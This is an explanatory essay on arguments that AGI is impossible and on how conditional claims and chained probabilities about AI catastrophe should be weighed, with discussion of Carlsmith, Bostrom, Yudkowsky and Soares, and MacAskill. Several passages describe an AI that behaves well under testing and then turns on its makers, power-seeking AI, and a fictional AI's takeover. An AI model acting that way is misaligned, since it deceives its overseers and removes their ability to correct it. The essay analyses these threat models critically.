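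*A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a 2026 paper on the limits of formal systems, argues that if human mathematical reasoning is itself a finite system of this kind, the incompleteness theorems apply to people as well. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that a standard set of axioms for arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert originally wanted, and that Gödel's sentence demands more. If so, machines never had the blind spot that Lucas and Penrose attributed to them, though some logicians will dispute whether Hilbert's sense is the right one.

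The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that the argument, if correct, would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. Even then, it would not rule out AGI, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, because an AGI only has to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and little of that work involves recognising one's own Gödel sentence. The argument would show only that computers lack this one ability, and Penrose's own view allows that machines using some other physical process might acquire it.

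*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about self-improvement. It proves that no computable procedure can certify without error whether a system is an AGI, even one the system runs on itself, and concludes that recursive self-improvement cannot work if it relies on such certificates. This seems right, but engineers don't rely on such certificates. They test a new model on many tasks and keep it if it does better, which is fallible but has worked well enough so far. The paper also recommends that anyone who claims to have AGI say which tasks they mean and on what budget, which is more useful here.

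### Dreyfus on rules, and Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a less mathematical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers were trying to write down what people know as facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver can sense that a car ahead is about to pull out without being able to list everything that went into the judgement. Researchers who tried to turn that judgement into rules would need further rules for deciding when each rule was relevant, then more rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in a shared world.

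Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of the 1970s. His argument, if sound, rules out any AGI or superintelligence built from explicit rules. It applies much less clearly to neural networks, which learn patterns from examples without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus saw the difference and took networks more seriously, but he still doubted that a network could learn to generalise as people do without a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Language models have since learned a great deal from text alone about what is relevant in everyday situations. It is less clear whether they can learn bodily skills this way, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no suitable training data for practical intelligence could ever exist.

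Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is about what they call complex systems, such as organisms and societies, which keep changing, respond to context and never settle into a stable set of possible states. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can find an adequate model of a complex system, so no computer can reproduce the behaviour of one, including human intelligence.

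The formal part of the case depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which the average across many players is a poor guide to how any one player will do. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so mean wealth across a huge number of players grows 5 percent a round, or more than a hundredfold over 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds and loses half. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 rounds the typical player has about half a percent of the original stake.

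Machine learning has a similar weakness. If a model makes few errors on a large set of test cases it did not see in training, statistical theory nearly guarantees that it will make few errors on new cases from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that new cases in human life never come from the same distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but this does not prove that failure is certain. People have no guarantee either when they learn from a limited past and then face situations that differ from it, yet Landgrebe and Smith say themselves that the brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation. As materialists, they must accept that a physical system does this, and that evolution produced it without a mathematical model of anything. They need a reason why training could never produce another such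 system, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not provide one.

If the argument were sound, AGI would be technically impossible, and so would superintelligence, since a superintelligence could do everything an AGI can. A limited intelligence explosion might still be possible. AI systems that were good only at AI research could improve one another quickly, at least until progress required the general abilities that Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never have.

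### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The most precise impossibility claim of recent years comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle. They set out to prove that learning from data cannot produce it in practice.

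They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Her data on human behaviour contain no errors, she can collect as much as she has time for, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm A that does slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all available behaviours. If a person might do either of two things out of ten available, random choice succeeds 20 percent of the time. A has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), where n measures the size of the situation. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

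The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. In that problem, you get samples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and you have to determine whether some short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You know that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, you could give it the samples and test the algorithm it produced on fresh ones. A good score would mean that a perfect program exists, and a score near chance would mean that none does. So if the problem is intractable, Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

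van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in loose tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identified the gap in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The paper he criticises introduces its data as records of what people do, but its proof requires a learning method to work on any data that a fast program could generate. That includes data with no learnable pattern, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is far more orderly than that. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. The proof therefore shows that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of them.

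Guerzhoy also shows that the mathematics of the proof doesn't change if you replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Learning to label the photographs should therefore be intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn which images are brighter than average grey.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out scrambling functions by hand, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that people would often need pen and paper, and that the learning task may become easier if the data include their working. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for learning methods that suit human behaviour particularly well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees that nobody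 has shown AGI to be inevitable.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either evolution had astronomical luck or a basic assumption of computer science, that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, is false. Such luck is less absurd than it sounds, because only a lucky planet would have anyone on it to ask the question. But luck is a weaker explanation for how children learn. More than a hundred million are born every year, and nearly all learn to behave like people from a modest amount of experience. Human behaviour is therefore learnable for a learner that starts with the right structure. How hard it is to find a suitable structure for a machine remains an open question.

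If the proof had worked, it would have shown that human-like AGI by machine learning is technically impossible, but not that it is physically impossible. It would not have ruled out a superintelligence that behaves nothing like people, or an intelligence explosion driven by such systems, because the theorem is only about human-like behaviour.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

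The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean checks that every step follows, and experts then have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards the final one, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

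These proofs don't refute Lucas and Penrose, because any theorem that Lean accepts is provable in a formal system, and Gödel's result doesn't rule out a machine proving it. But the proofs do make it hard to claim that machines lack mathematical insight in general, and that claim gave the argument much of its appeal.

They are a bigger problem for Landgrebe and Smith, who predicted in October 2026 that machines "will not be able to cope with token sequences" missing from their training material. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so none could have been in the training material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules, and that their argument was about open-ended settings such as conversation and social life. That would be a fair defence of the theory, but they would have to give up the prediction as they worded it.

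Landgrebe and Smith's other evidence is an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, along with signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Leaked answers raise models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. They concede that a broken benchmark does not show that models lack the ability it was supposed to measure.

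No human writes 17 million lines of proof, so a system that helps to do so is not behaving like a person. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would therefore not apply to it, even if the theorem's own proof were repaired. Most AI companies understand AGI as the ability to get work done. A "decoy" that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may be a poor model of human psychology, which is what the cognitive scientists mainly care about, but it is doing real mathematics. Such mathematical results still fall well short of showing that AGI exists, since a system can be superb at mathematics and unreliable at running an office.

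### What may we suppose a superintelligence could do?

Impossibility arguments set a very high bar for what counts as "possible". The legal scholar John Danaher pointed out in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that some arguments about the dangers of superintelligence set a very low one.

Danaher criticised a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested testing an advanced AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise it was under test, behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and then turn on its makers. Danaher compares this to some religious philosophers' reply to the problem of evil. When a critic points to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, they answer that God may have purposes beyond our understanding. In both cases, the appeal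 to a being far cleverer than we are blocks the inference from how things seem to how they are, and it's hard to see what evidence could ever count.

Danaher adds that if an AI could hide its abilities this well, one might already be doing so. For all we know, Google's self-driving car was hiding its abilities in 2015. One response is that this is absurd and that the debate has "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that it gives too much weight to merely possible scenarios. The opposite response is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between these responses, but asks what the standard should be and leaves the question to others.

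One sense of "possible" is that we don't know enough to rule something out. But being unable to rule out that a superintelligence would find a way to do something does not show that a way exists. Some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence removes. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Nor could it read a message encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once, because without the key every message of that length is equally likely. But people deceive one another all the time, so Bostrom's scenario of an AI deceiving its testers needs no unknown powers, at least in its simpler forms. The versions in which an AI conceals its plans from engineers who can inspect its inner workings need more support.

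The philosopher Jeroen Hopster proposes a stricter general standard in *Future value change* (2022). He is writing about how moral values might change, where the range of imaginable futures is also enormous, and he wants to limit discussion to "realistic" possibilities. These must be compatible with what we know, and there must also be some positive reason to believe in them, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. For example, the geological record contains mass extinctions and very large rises in sea level, which is a reason to take extreme long-term climate change seriously. Hopster rejects Danaher's imagined world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, because there is no positive reason to believe in it, even though nothing we know strictly excludes it.

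By this standard, AGI is clearly a realistic possibility in 2026. Brains are a precedent for general intelligence, and training on large amounts of data is a mechanism that has already produced broad, if uneven, abilities. Superintelligence has precedents in single fields, such as chess, but none across nearly all fields at once. An intelligence explosion has a mechanism in outline, because AI systems already help build their successors, but nobody has seen such an explosion. Whether it is realistic depends on whether that mechanism is strong enough, so it needs more evidence than AGI does.

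Hopster's test works well for ruling out idle speculation, but it can fail badly when the mechanism is still undiscovered. In the summer of 1933, no physicist could have described a workable way to release nuclear energy on a large scale, and Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, soon dismissed the idea as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September, and atomic bombs existed twelve years later.

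## What follows, and what does not, from a conditional about future AI?

Suppose a sceptic grants that a singularity is possible, in whichever sense the other side prefers, and that humanity would die out if there were one. Together, these concessions give the sceptic no reason to expect humanity to die out, because neither is about how likely a singularity is.

### From "possibly" to "will"

A lottery ticket might win, and if it wins, its owner will be rich. It doesn't follow that the owner will be rich, and almost no ticket owners get rich this way. In general, "possibly A" and "if A, then C" do not imply C.

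They may not even yield "possibly C". For example, someone standing on a roof with no intention of jumping can truthfully say, "Either I won't jump or I'll fly," simply because they won't jump. They could jump, but it doesn't follow that they might fly. The statement is true because of what actually happens, and it gives no information about what would happen if they jumped.

"Possibly C" does follow if the conditional holds in every situation that counts as possible. C is then true in any possible situation where A is true, so C is possible.

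A conditional applies only to the kind of possibility it is about, though. Many conditionals about AI are meant to hold only for systems built roughly as companies build them now. The argument from the human brain suggests that some physical object could think much better than we do, but building it might require methods nobody has thought of, in which case a conditional about today's methods wouldn't cover it.

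### "If it happens" and "if it can happen"

The disputed argument about a singularity depends on confusing what follows if something happens with what follows if it can happen. People rarely make this mistake about rivers. "If the river rises another metre, the cellar will flood" can be true while "if the river can rise another metre, the cellar will flood" is false, because rivers often don't rise as far as they can.

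One plausible claim is that if AI systems run companies, the law will have to settle who pays when one of them breaks a contract. It describes a need that would arise in a world with such systems. Changing "run" to "could run" turns the claim into a demand for legislation today, which the reasons for the original claim don't support. Vinge's claim that a singularity will happen if it is possible has the same kind of condition, but he saw that it needed its own argument, which was the one about competition.

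Some claims that begin "if it can happen" are reasonable. For example, if a river can rise another metre, people who live beside it should find out how often it does.

### Three readings of "if"

Logic textbooks teach the material conditional, which treats "if A, then C" as "not-A or C", false only when A is true and C is false. This works well in mathematics but goes wrong when people are unsure whether A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) shows this with an example about an American election. A voter can reasonably think the Republicans will lose and reject the claim that if they win, they will double income tax. On the material reading, these opinions conflict, because anyone who thinks the Republicans will probably lose must also think the conditional is probably true.

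The same thing happens with a singularity. Let A be "there is a singularity this century" and C be "humanity dies out this century". Suppose that P(A) = 0.1 and P(C|A) = 0.9.

| What happens | Probability | Is "not-A or C" true? |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity, and humanity dies out | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Yes |
| A singularity, and humanity survives | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | No |
| No singularity | 0.90 | Yes |

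"Not-A or C" has a probability of 0.99, but "A and C" has a probability of only 0.09. Most of the 0.99 comes from futures in which there is no singularity. Even if a singularity were much safer, with P(C|A) at 0.5, the material conditional "if there is a singularity, humanity dies out" would still have a probability of 0.95, and so would "if there is a singularity, humanity survives". On this reading, anyone who doubts that there will be a singularity would have to be nearly certain of both conditionals.

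A true material conditional can also mislead. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, cited in the encyclopedia, someone says "You won't eat those and live" about some harmless mushrooms. The hearer is tricked into not eating them, which makes the statement true. "Either nobody builds a superintelligence or everyone dies" could likewise be true just because nobody builds one.

Indicative conditionals are the ordinary ones, such as "if the train is late, we'll miss the film". According to one leading theory, people judge "if A, then C" by supposing that A is true and asking how likely C would then be. In the example this is P(C|A), or 0.9, and it doesn't depend on how likely A is. Philosophers still disagree about whether such conditionals are strictly true or false, but this reading fits what forecasters do.

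It also explains how someone can reject a conditional without accepting its antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives the example of an atheist who denies that if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven. On the material reading, this denial would commit the atheist to God's existence. Similarly, people can deny that a superintelligence would kill everyone without expecting anyone to build one.

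We judge an indicative conditional by holding fixed what we know, and a counterfactual conditional by considering how things would have gone if something had been different. The indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, because somebody shot him. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was waiting. The same distinction applies to claims about AI. "If a company built a superintelligence in 2024, it kept the fact secret" is very plausible, because nobody has heard of one. "If a company had built a superintelligence in 2024, it would have kept the fact secret" is much more doubtful, because the company might well have announced it.

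In claims about the future, choosing "will" or "would" often makes little difference, and theorists disagree about how to classify such claims. The evidence a claim needs depends on which facts the writer keeps fixed. For example, a claim about what superintelligence would do to today's society needs different evidence from a claim about what it will do to whatever society exists when it arrives.

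### From a conditional to a forecast

To get from P(C|A) to the probability of C, one also needs to know how likely A is, and how likely C is without A:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not-A) × P(C|not-A)

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that humanity dies out this century without a singularity. Then P(C) is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and nearly all of the risk comes from the singularity. Now suppose C is instead "most of today's office jobs disappear", which has a 30 percent chance even without a singularity. Then P(C) is 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36, and three quarters of it comes from futures with no singularity, so someone worried about office jobs would learn more by studying ordinary automation. Without any figure for P(C|not-A), we know only that P(C) is between 0.09 and 0.99.

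People can also agree about P(C) for opposite reasons. If we ignore other causes of extinction, someone who puts P(A) at 0.1 and P(C|A) at 0.9 gets a P(C) of 9 percent, and so does someone who puts P(A) at 0.9 and P(C|A) at 0.1. If convincing evidence appeared that a singularity had begun, the first person's estimate would rise to 90 percent and the second's to only 10. It is therefore more useful to ask people for the two separate figures than for P(C) alone.

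### How chains of conditionals fail

Arguments about AI often link several conditionals together: if A, then B; if B, then C; so if A, then C. This is valid for material conditionals, but not for the ones people ordinarily use. Consider:

1. If governments ban the training of larger AI models, companies will stop training them.
2. If companies stop training larger models, it will be because larger models no longer pay.
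3. So if governments ban the training of larger models, companies will stop because larger models no longer pay.

Both premises could be reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd. When people judge the claim about profits, they imagine companies stopping for the most likely reason, which is that the models disappoint, and not because of a ban. To fix the argument, they would have to judge that claim assuming both that governments have banned the training and that companies have stopped. In symbols, P(C|A) can be low even when P(B|A) and P(C|B) are high, but a high P(B|A) and a high P(C|A and B) guarantee that it is high.

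*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* gives another example of lost information. The writer is about to meet someone and wonders how many children they have. The number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, a whole number that a computer can store in 32 binary digits. More than 99.9 percent of those integers are above a million, so the writer concludes that the stranger very probably has more than a million children. Each step looks fine, but the argument leaves out the information that the number is a count of someone's children. The post accuses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, of a similar mistake in its case that AI is dangerous. An argument would make this mistake if it went from "the AI will have some goals" to "most possible goals are bad for people" to "the AI's goals will be bad for people", because engineers don't pick goals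 at random from all the possible ones. Training might still produce bad goals, but one has to examine training to show that.

A chain can also fail when a writer defends a weak version of a claim but relies on a stronger one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies this problem in the argument that advanced AI would try to take power from humanity. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, including money, computers and influence. The paper argues that the leading defences of this idea do not support a version strong enough for the conclusion. Some extra power plausibly helps with most goals, but it takes a much stronger argument to show that AI systems would keep acquiring power until people permanently had none.

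### Using the same conditional in either direction

Someone who accepts "if A, then C" should accept C if they also accept A (modus ponens), and should reject A if they are sure that C is false (modus tollens). The conditional alone doesn't favour either inference. Two readers of an essay on superintelligence may agree that if superintelligence arrives, human beings will soon stop running the world. One may expect superintelligence and so accept that outcome, while the other may find the outcome so incredible that they conclude superintelligence isn't coming. The second reader's inference is valid, but they need a better reason for disbelieving the outcome than its unfamiliarity.

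For a conditional "if A, then C", P(C) is at least P(A) × P(C|A), so P(A) is at most P(C) / P(C|A). Someone who thinks humanity has at most a 1 percent chance of dying out this century, and that a singularity would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, must therefore put the chance of a singularity this century at about 1.1 percent or less. If that seems far too low to them, they have to revise at least one of the other two figures.

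### Eliasmith's "good theory"

The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith argued that artificial minds were coming. Daniela Hill replied that the best argument that could be reconstructed from his paper was circular. Eliasmith answered that a simple modus ponens was enough: if we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, we can build an agent with a mind. We have a good and improving theory, and we will have the technology within 50 years. So within 50 years we will be able to build an agent with a mind.

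This argument is valid and isn't circular, but the conditional contributes very little to it. If "a good theory" means one that contains everything an engineer needs to know to build a mind, then of course people with such a theory and the right technology could build one. The only difficulty is showing that we have such a theory or soon will. If "a good theory" only means one that explains a lot of data about brains, the antecedent is much easier to defend, but the conditional is open to doubt, because astronomers have an excellent theory of stars and can't build one. The argument works only if "good" means the same thing both times. Eliasmith knew that the argument depended on its premises, and he said that most of his paper was about their plausibility.

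He also thought that formal logic was the wrong way to assess the paper, which he described as something like a series of inferences to the best explanation. That means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. This kind of inference can support the claim that a theory of the brain is right, because there are observations for the theory to explain. It is less suited to the claim about the next 50 years, because nobody has observed the technology yet. That claim is a forecast and needs support from trends or plans.

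Rejecting the antecedent wouldn't refute the conclusion either. A good theory may be enough to build a mind without being necessary. Engineers built language models without an adequate theory of the brain. Nobody has shown that these models have minds, but they do many things that people once thought required one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts a number on every step of the argument, which the shorter arguments don't do. Each estimate assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems in question outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and they also make plans and understand what gaining power over people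 would achieve. Carlsmith puts less emphasis than some on recursive self-improvement, so this isn't strictly an argument about a singularity, but it is probably the best-known worked example of a long conditional argument about AI.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
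| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Low and high guesses for each premise had originally given products from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and Carlsmith's central estimate had moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on mood. One should expect such a wide range from multiplying six uncertain numbers. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates raises the product to 12 percent, and subtracting ten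 points from each lowers it to 2 percent.

The table also shows how much the estimate depends on the "if". Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own forecasts for the premise about feasibility. Someone who regards it as certain gets about 8 percent, and someone who regards the incentives as certain too gets about 10 percent. So showing that the systems are feasible does not show that a catastrophe is likely, at least on Carlsmith's other figures. But Carlsmith gave the third premise a lower probability partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to control what AI systems aim at, so that figure may change if the systems arrive much sooner.

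Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried the exercise without first looking at Carlsmith's numbers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he got 3 percent, then about 4 after deciding that one of his estimates was too low. That this is close to Carlsmith's 5 percent is some reassurance that Carlsmith's figures aren't eccentric. It is weaker evidence that 5 percent is right, because both men used the same six premises, and any fault in how they divide up the problem would affect both answers.

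### Does multiplying steps make everything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to less than 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, he then had at most a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. *Multiple stage fallacy* tells this story and uses its title as the name for splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. Yudkowsky warns that this can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero".

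The probability that several things all happen is the product of the conditional probabilities, so multiplying is correct, but people tend to supply the wrong probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that each later stage has to be judged as it would look after all the earlier ones had gone through. Silver was probably still picturing the candidate of August 2015 rather than one who had just won four times.

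A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 10 percent chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.95, and a 90 percent chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.45. At the start, the probability of passing any given stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5, and multiplying this by itself for all six stages gives 1.6 percent. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, and the chance of passing the fifth is about 79 percent. The true probability of passing all six is 8 percent, five times the naive figure.

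The premises about AI could be connected in the same way. If it is very hard to build powerful systems that don't seek power, that may be because people understand the systems poorly, which would also make them worse at containing the damage. Carlsmith listed this problem among the possible biases, along with people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5 percent. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Carlsmith admits, someone used to one set of numbers will tend to choose others that agree with it.

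Carlsmith points out that combining steps into very few premises can also hide how many things have to go right, or wrong, for the conclusion to be true. Some outcomes do need many conditions. A Moon landing, for example, needed a rocket, a lander, a guidance computer and a way home, and a forecaster in 1960 would not have made a better forecast by refusing to consider them separately.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by MIRI researcher Max Harms, makes a more specific objection. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) kills or disempowers everyone. He multiplied five chances: 90 percent that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30 percent that more sophisticated methods fail too, 40 percent that no frightening near miss leads people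 to shut the AI down, and 80 percent that the AI is able to win. Harms objects that some of the same techniques are used as grounds for optimism about both ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods. If ordinary training has failed, we should expect related methods to be more likely to fail too. If the more sophisticated methods have a 70 percent chance of failure instead of 30, the total rises to 6 percent.

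Harms also shows that the trick can produce a frightening answer as easily as a comforting one. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each of them. If someone vaguely assigns a 99 percent chance of survival to each year, the chance of surviving the century comes out at only 37 percent. The other 63 percent, the chance of disaster, comes from combining a hundred careless guesses, since nobody had any particular reason to think that a year like 2093 carries a 1 percent risk.

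### Several routes to the same outcome

A long chain of premises describes only one way an outcome could happen. AI might cause a disaster without seeking power, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit. Bentham's Bulldog gave about 8 percent to disasters from other uses of AI, which is three times the figure that Harms attacked.

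Kaj Sotala has argued that the danger from AI is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough to cause disaster. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum mapped such routes with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. If five independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent.

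But this reasoning can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. A writer who lists ten routes and gives each 5 percent, because 5 percent sounds modest, gets a combined probability of 40 percent. And routes are often not independent. If all ten require a singularity, and the chance of a singularity is 10 percent, their combined probability can't exceed 10 percent, however many routes the writer adds. Finding new ways for a superintelligence to cause harm raises P(C|A), not P(A). Raising P(A) would take more ways of reaching superintelligence, such as brain emulation in case machine learning stalls.

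In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from an argument of the form discussed here: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. In two of these stories the antecedent is false, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, extremely powerful systems exist but the conditional is false, either because of the systems' goals or because people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The probability of destruction is the probability that all four stories fail. If each story had a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, this would be about 6 percent.

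The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that this method tends to overestimate the risk when it misses ways to survive, while Carlsmith's tends to underestimate it when it misses ways to be destroyed. One easily overlooked way to survive is for many unfriendly superhuman AI systems to keep one another from taking over. Dung recommends using both methods and treating the results as a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful test, but the results are bounds only if the individual probabilities are right. An incomplete list of disasters can still give too high a total if the writer exaggerates the probability of each one.

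### A dispute about what follows: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book whose title is a conditional, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full version, which has a narrower antecedent. It applies to anyone who builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The consequent is unqualified, since Yudkowsky and Soares mean literally everyone.

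They also argue for the antecedent, though much more briefly. They say that companies are trying to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, that AI systems could speed up the research, and that no known law of physics rules it out. According to Harms, they consider the conditional an easy call, but don't say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. It is therefore hard to accuse them of dropping the "if" in their book, especially since they want an international treaty to prevent superintelligence from being built.

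They argue for the conditional roughly as follows. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by designing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Training a system to succeed tends to give it something like goals, which may not be the ones its makers intended, just as evolution selected people for having offspring and produced people who want ice cream. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for us and would win any conflict with us.

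Serious reviewers mostly attack the strength of this claim. Kraus thinks it depends on three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give AI systems the goals we want, whether a hostile one would actually defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first one exists. Kraus notes that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and change course. Kraus also observes that people could strengthen in advance every obstacle that Sable, the book's fictional AI, overcomes in taking over the world, such as security at biology laboratories. Finally, Kraus finds it implausible that a world with an AI like Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, would still have no serious safety testing or meaningful regulation. Nobody had proved the hypothesis when Kraus was writing in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude helped to prove it in November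 2026, but this doesn't test the book's conditional, since the proof doesn't make Claude a superintelligence.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. A more sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the conditional but would add "probably" before "dies". "Everyone dies" leaves hardly any room for safety research to succeed if companies carry on as they are, whereas "everyone probably dies" could mean a 40 percent chance of survival, and there might be ways to raise it.

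In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 1 to 40 percent. He is estimating P(C), while the book makes a claim about P(C|A), so the two aren't directly comparable. An AI takeover also need not kill everyone. But MacAskill does expect AI to speed up AI research enormously, so the disagreement can't be mainly about whether very powerful systems are coming. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all the safety work people could do, including work done with AI's help, would be insufficient. Because he isn't that confident, he favours many partial measures at once, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt.

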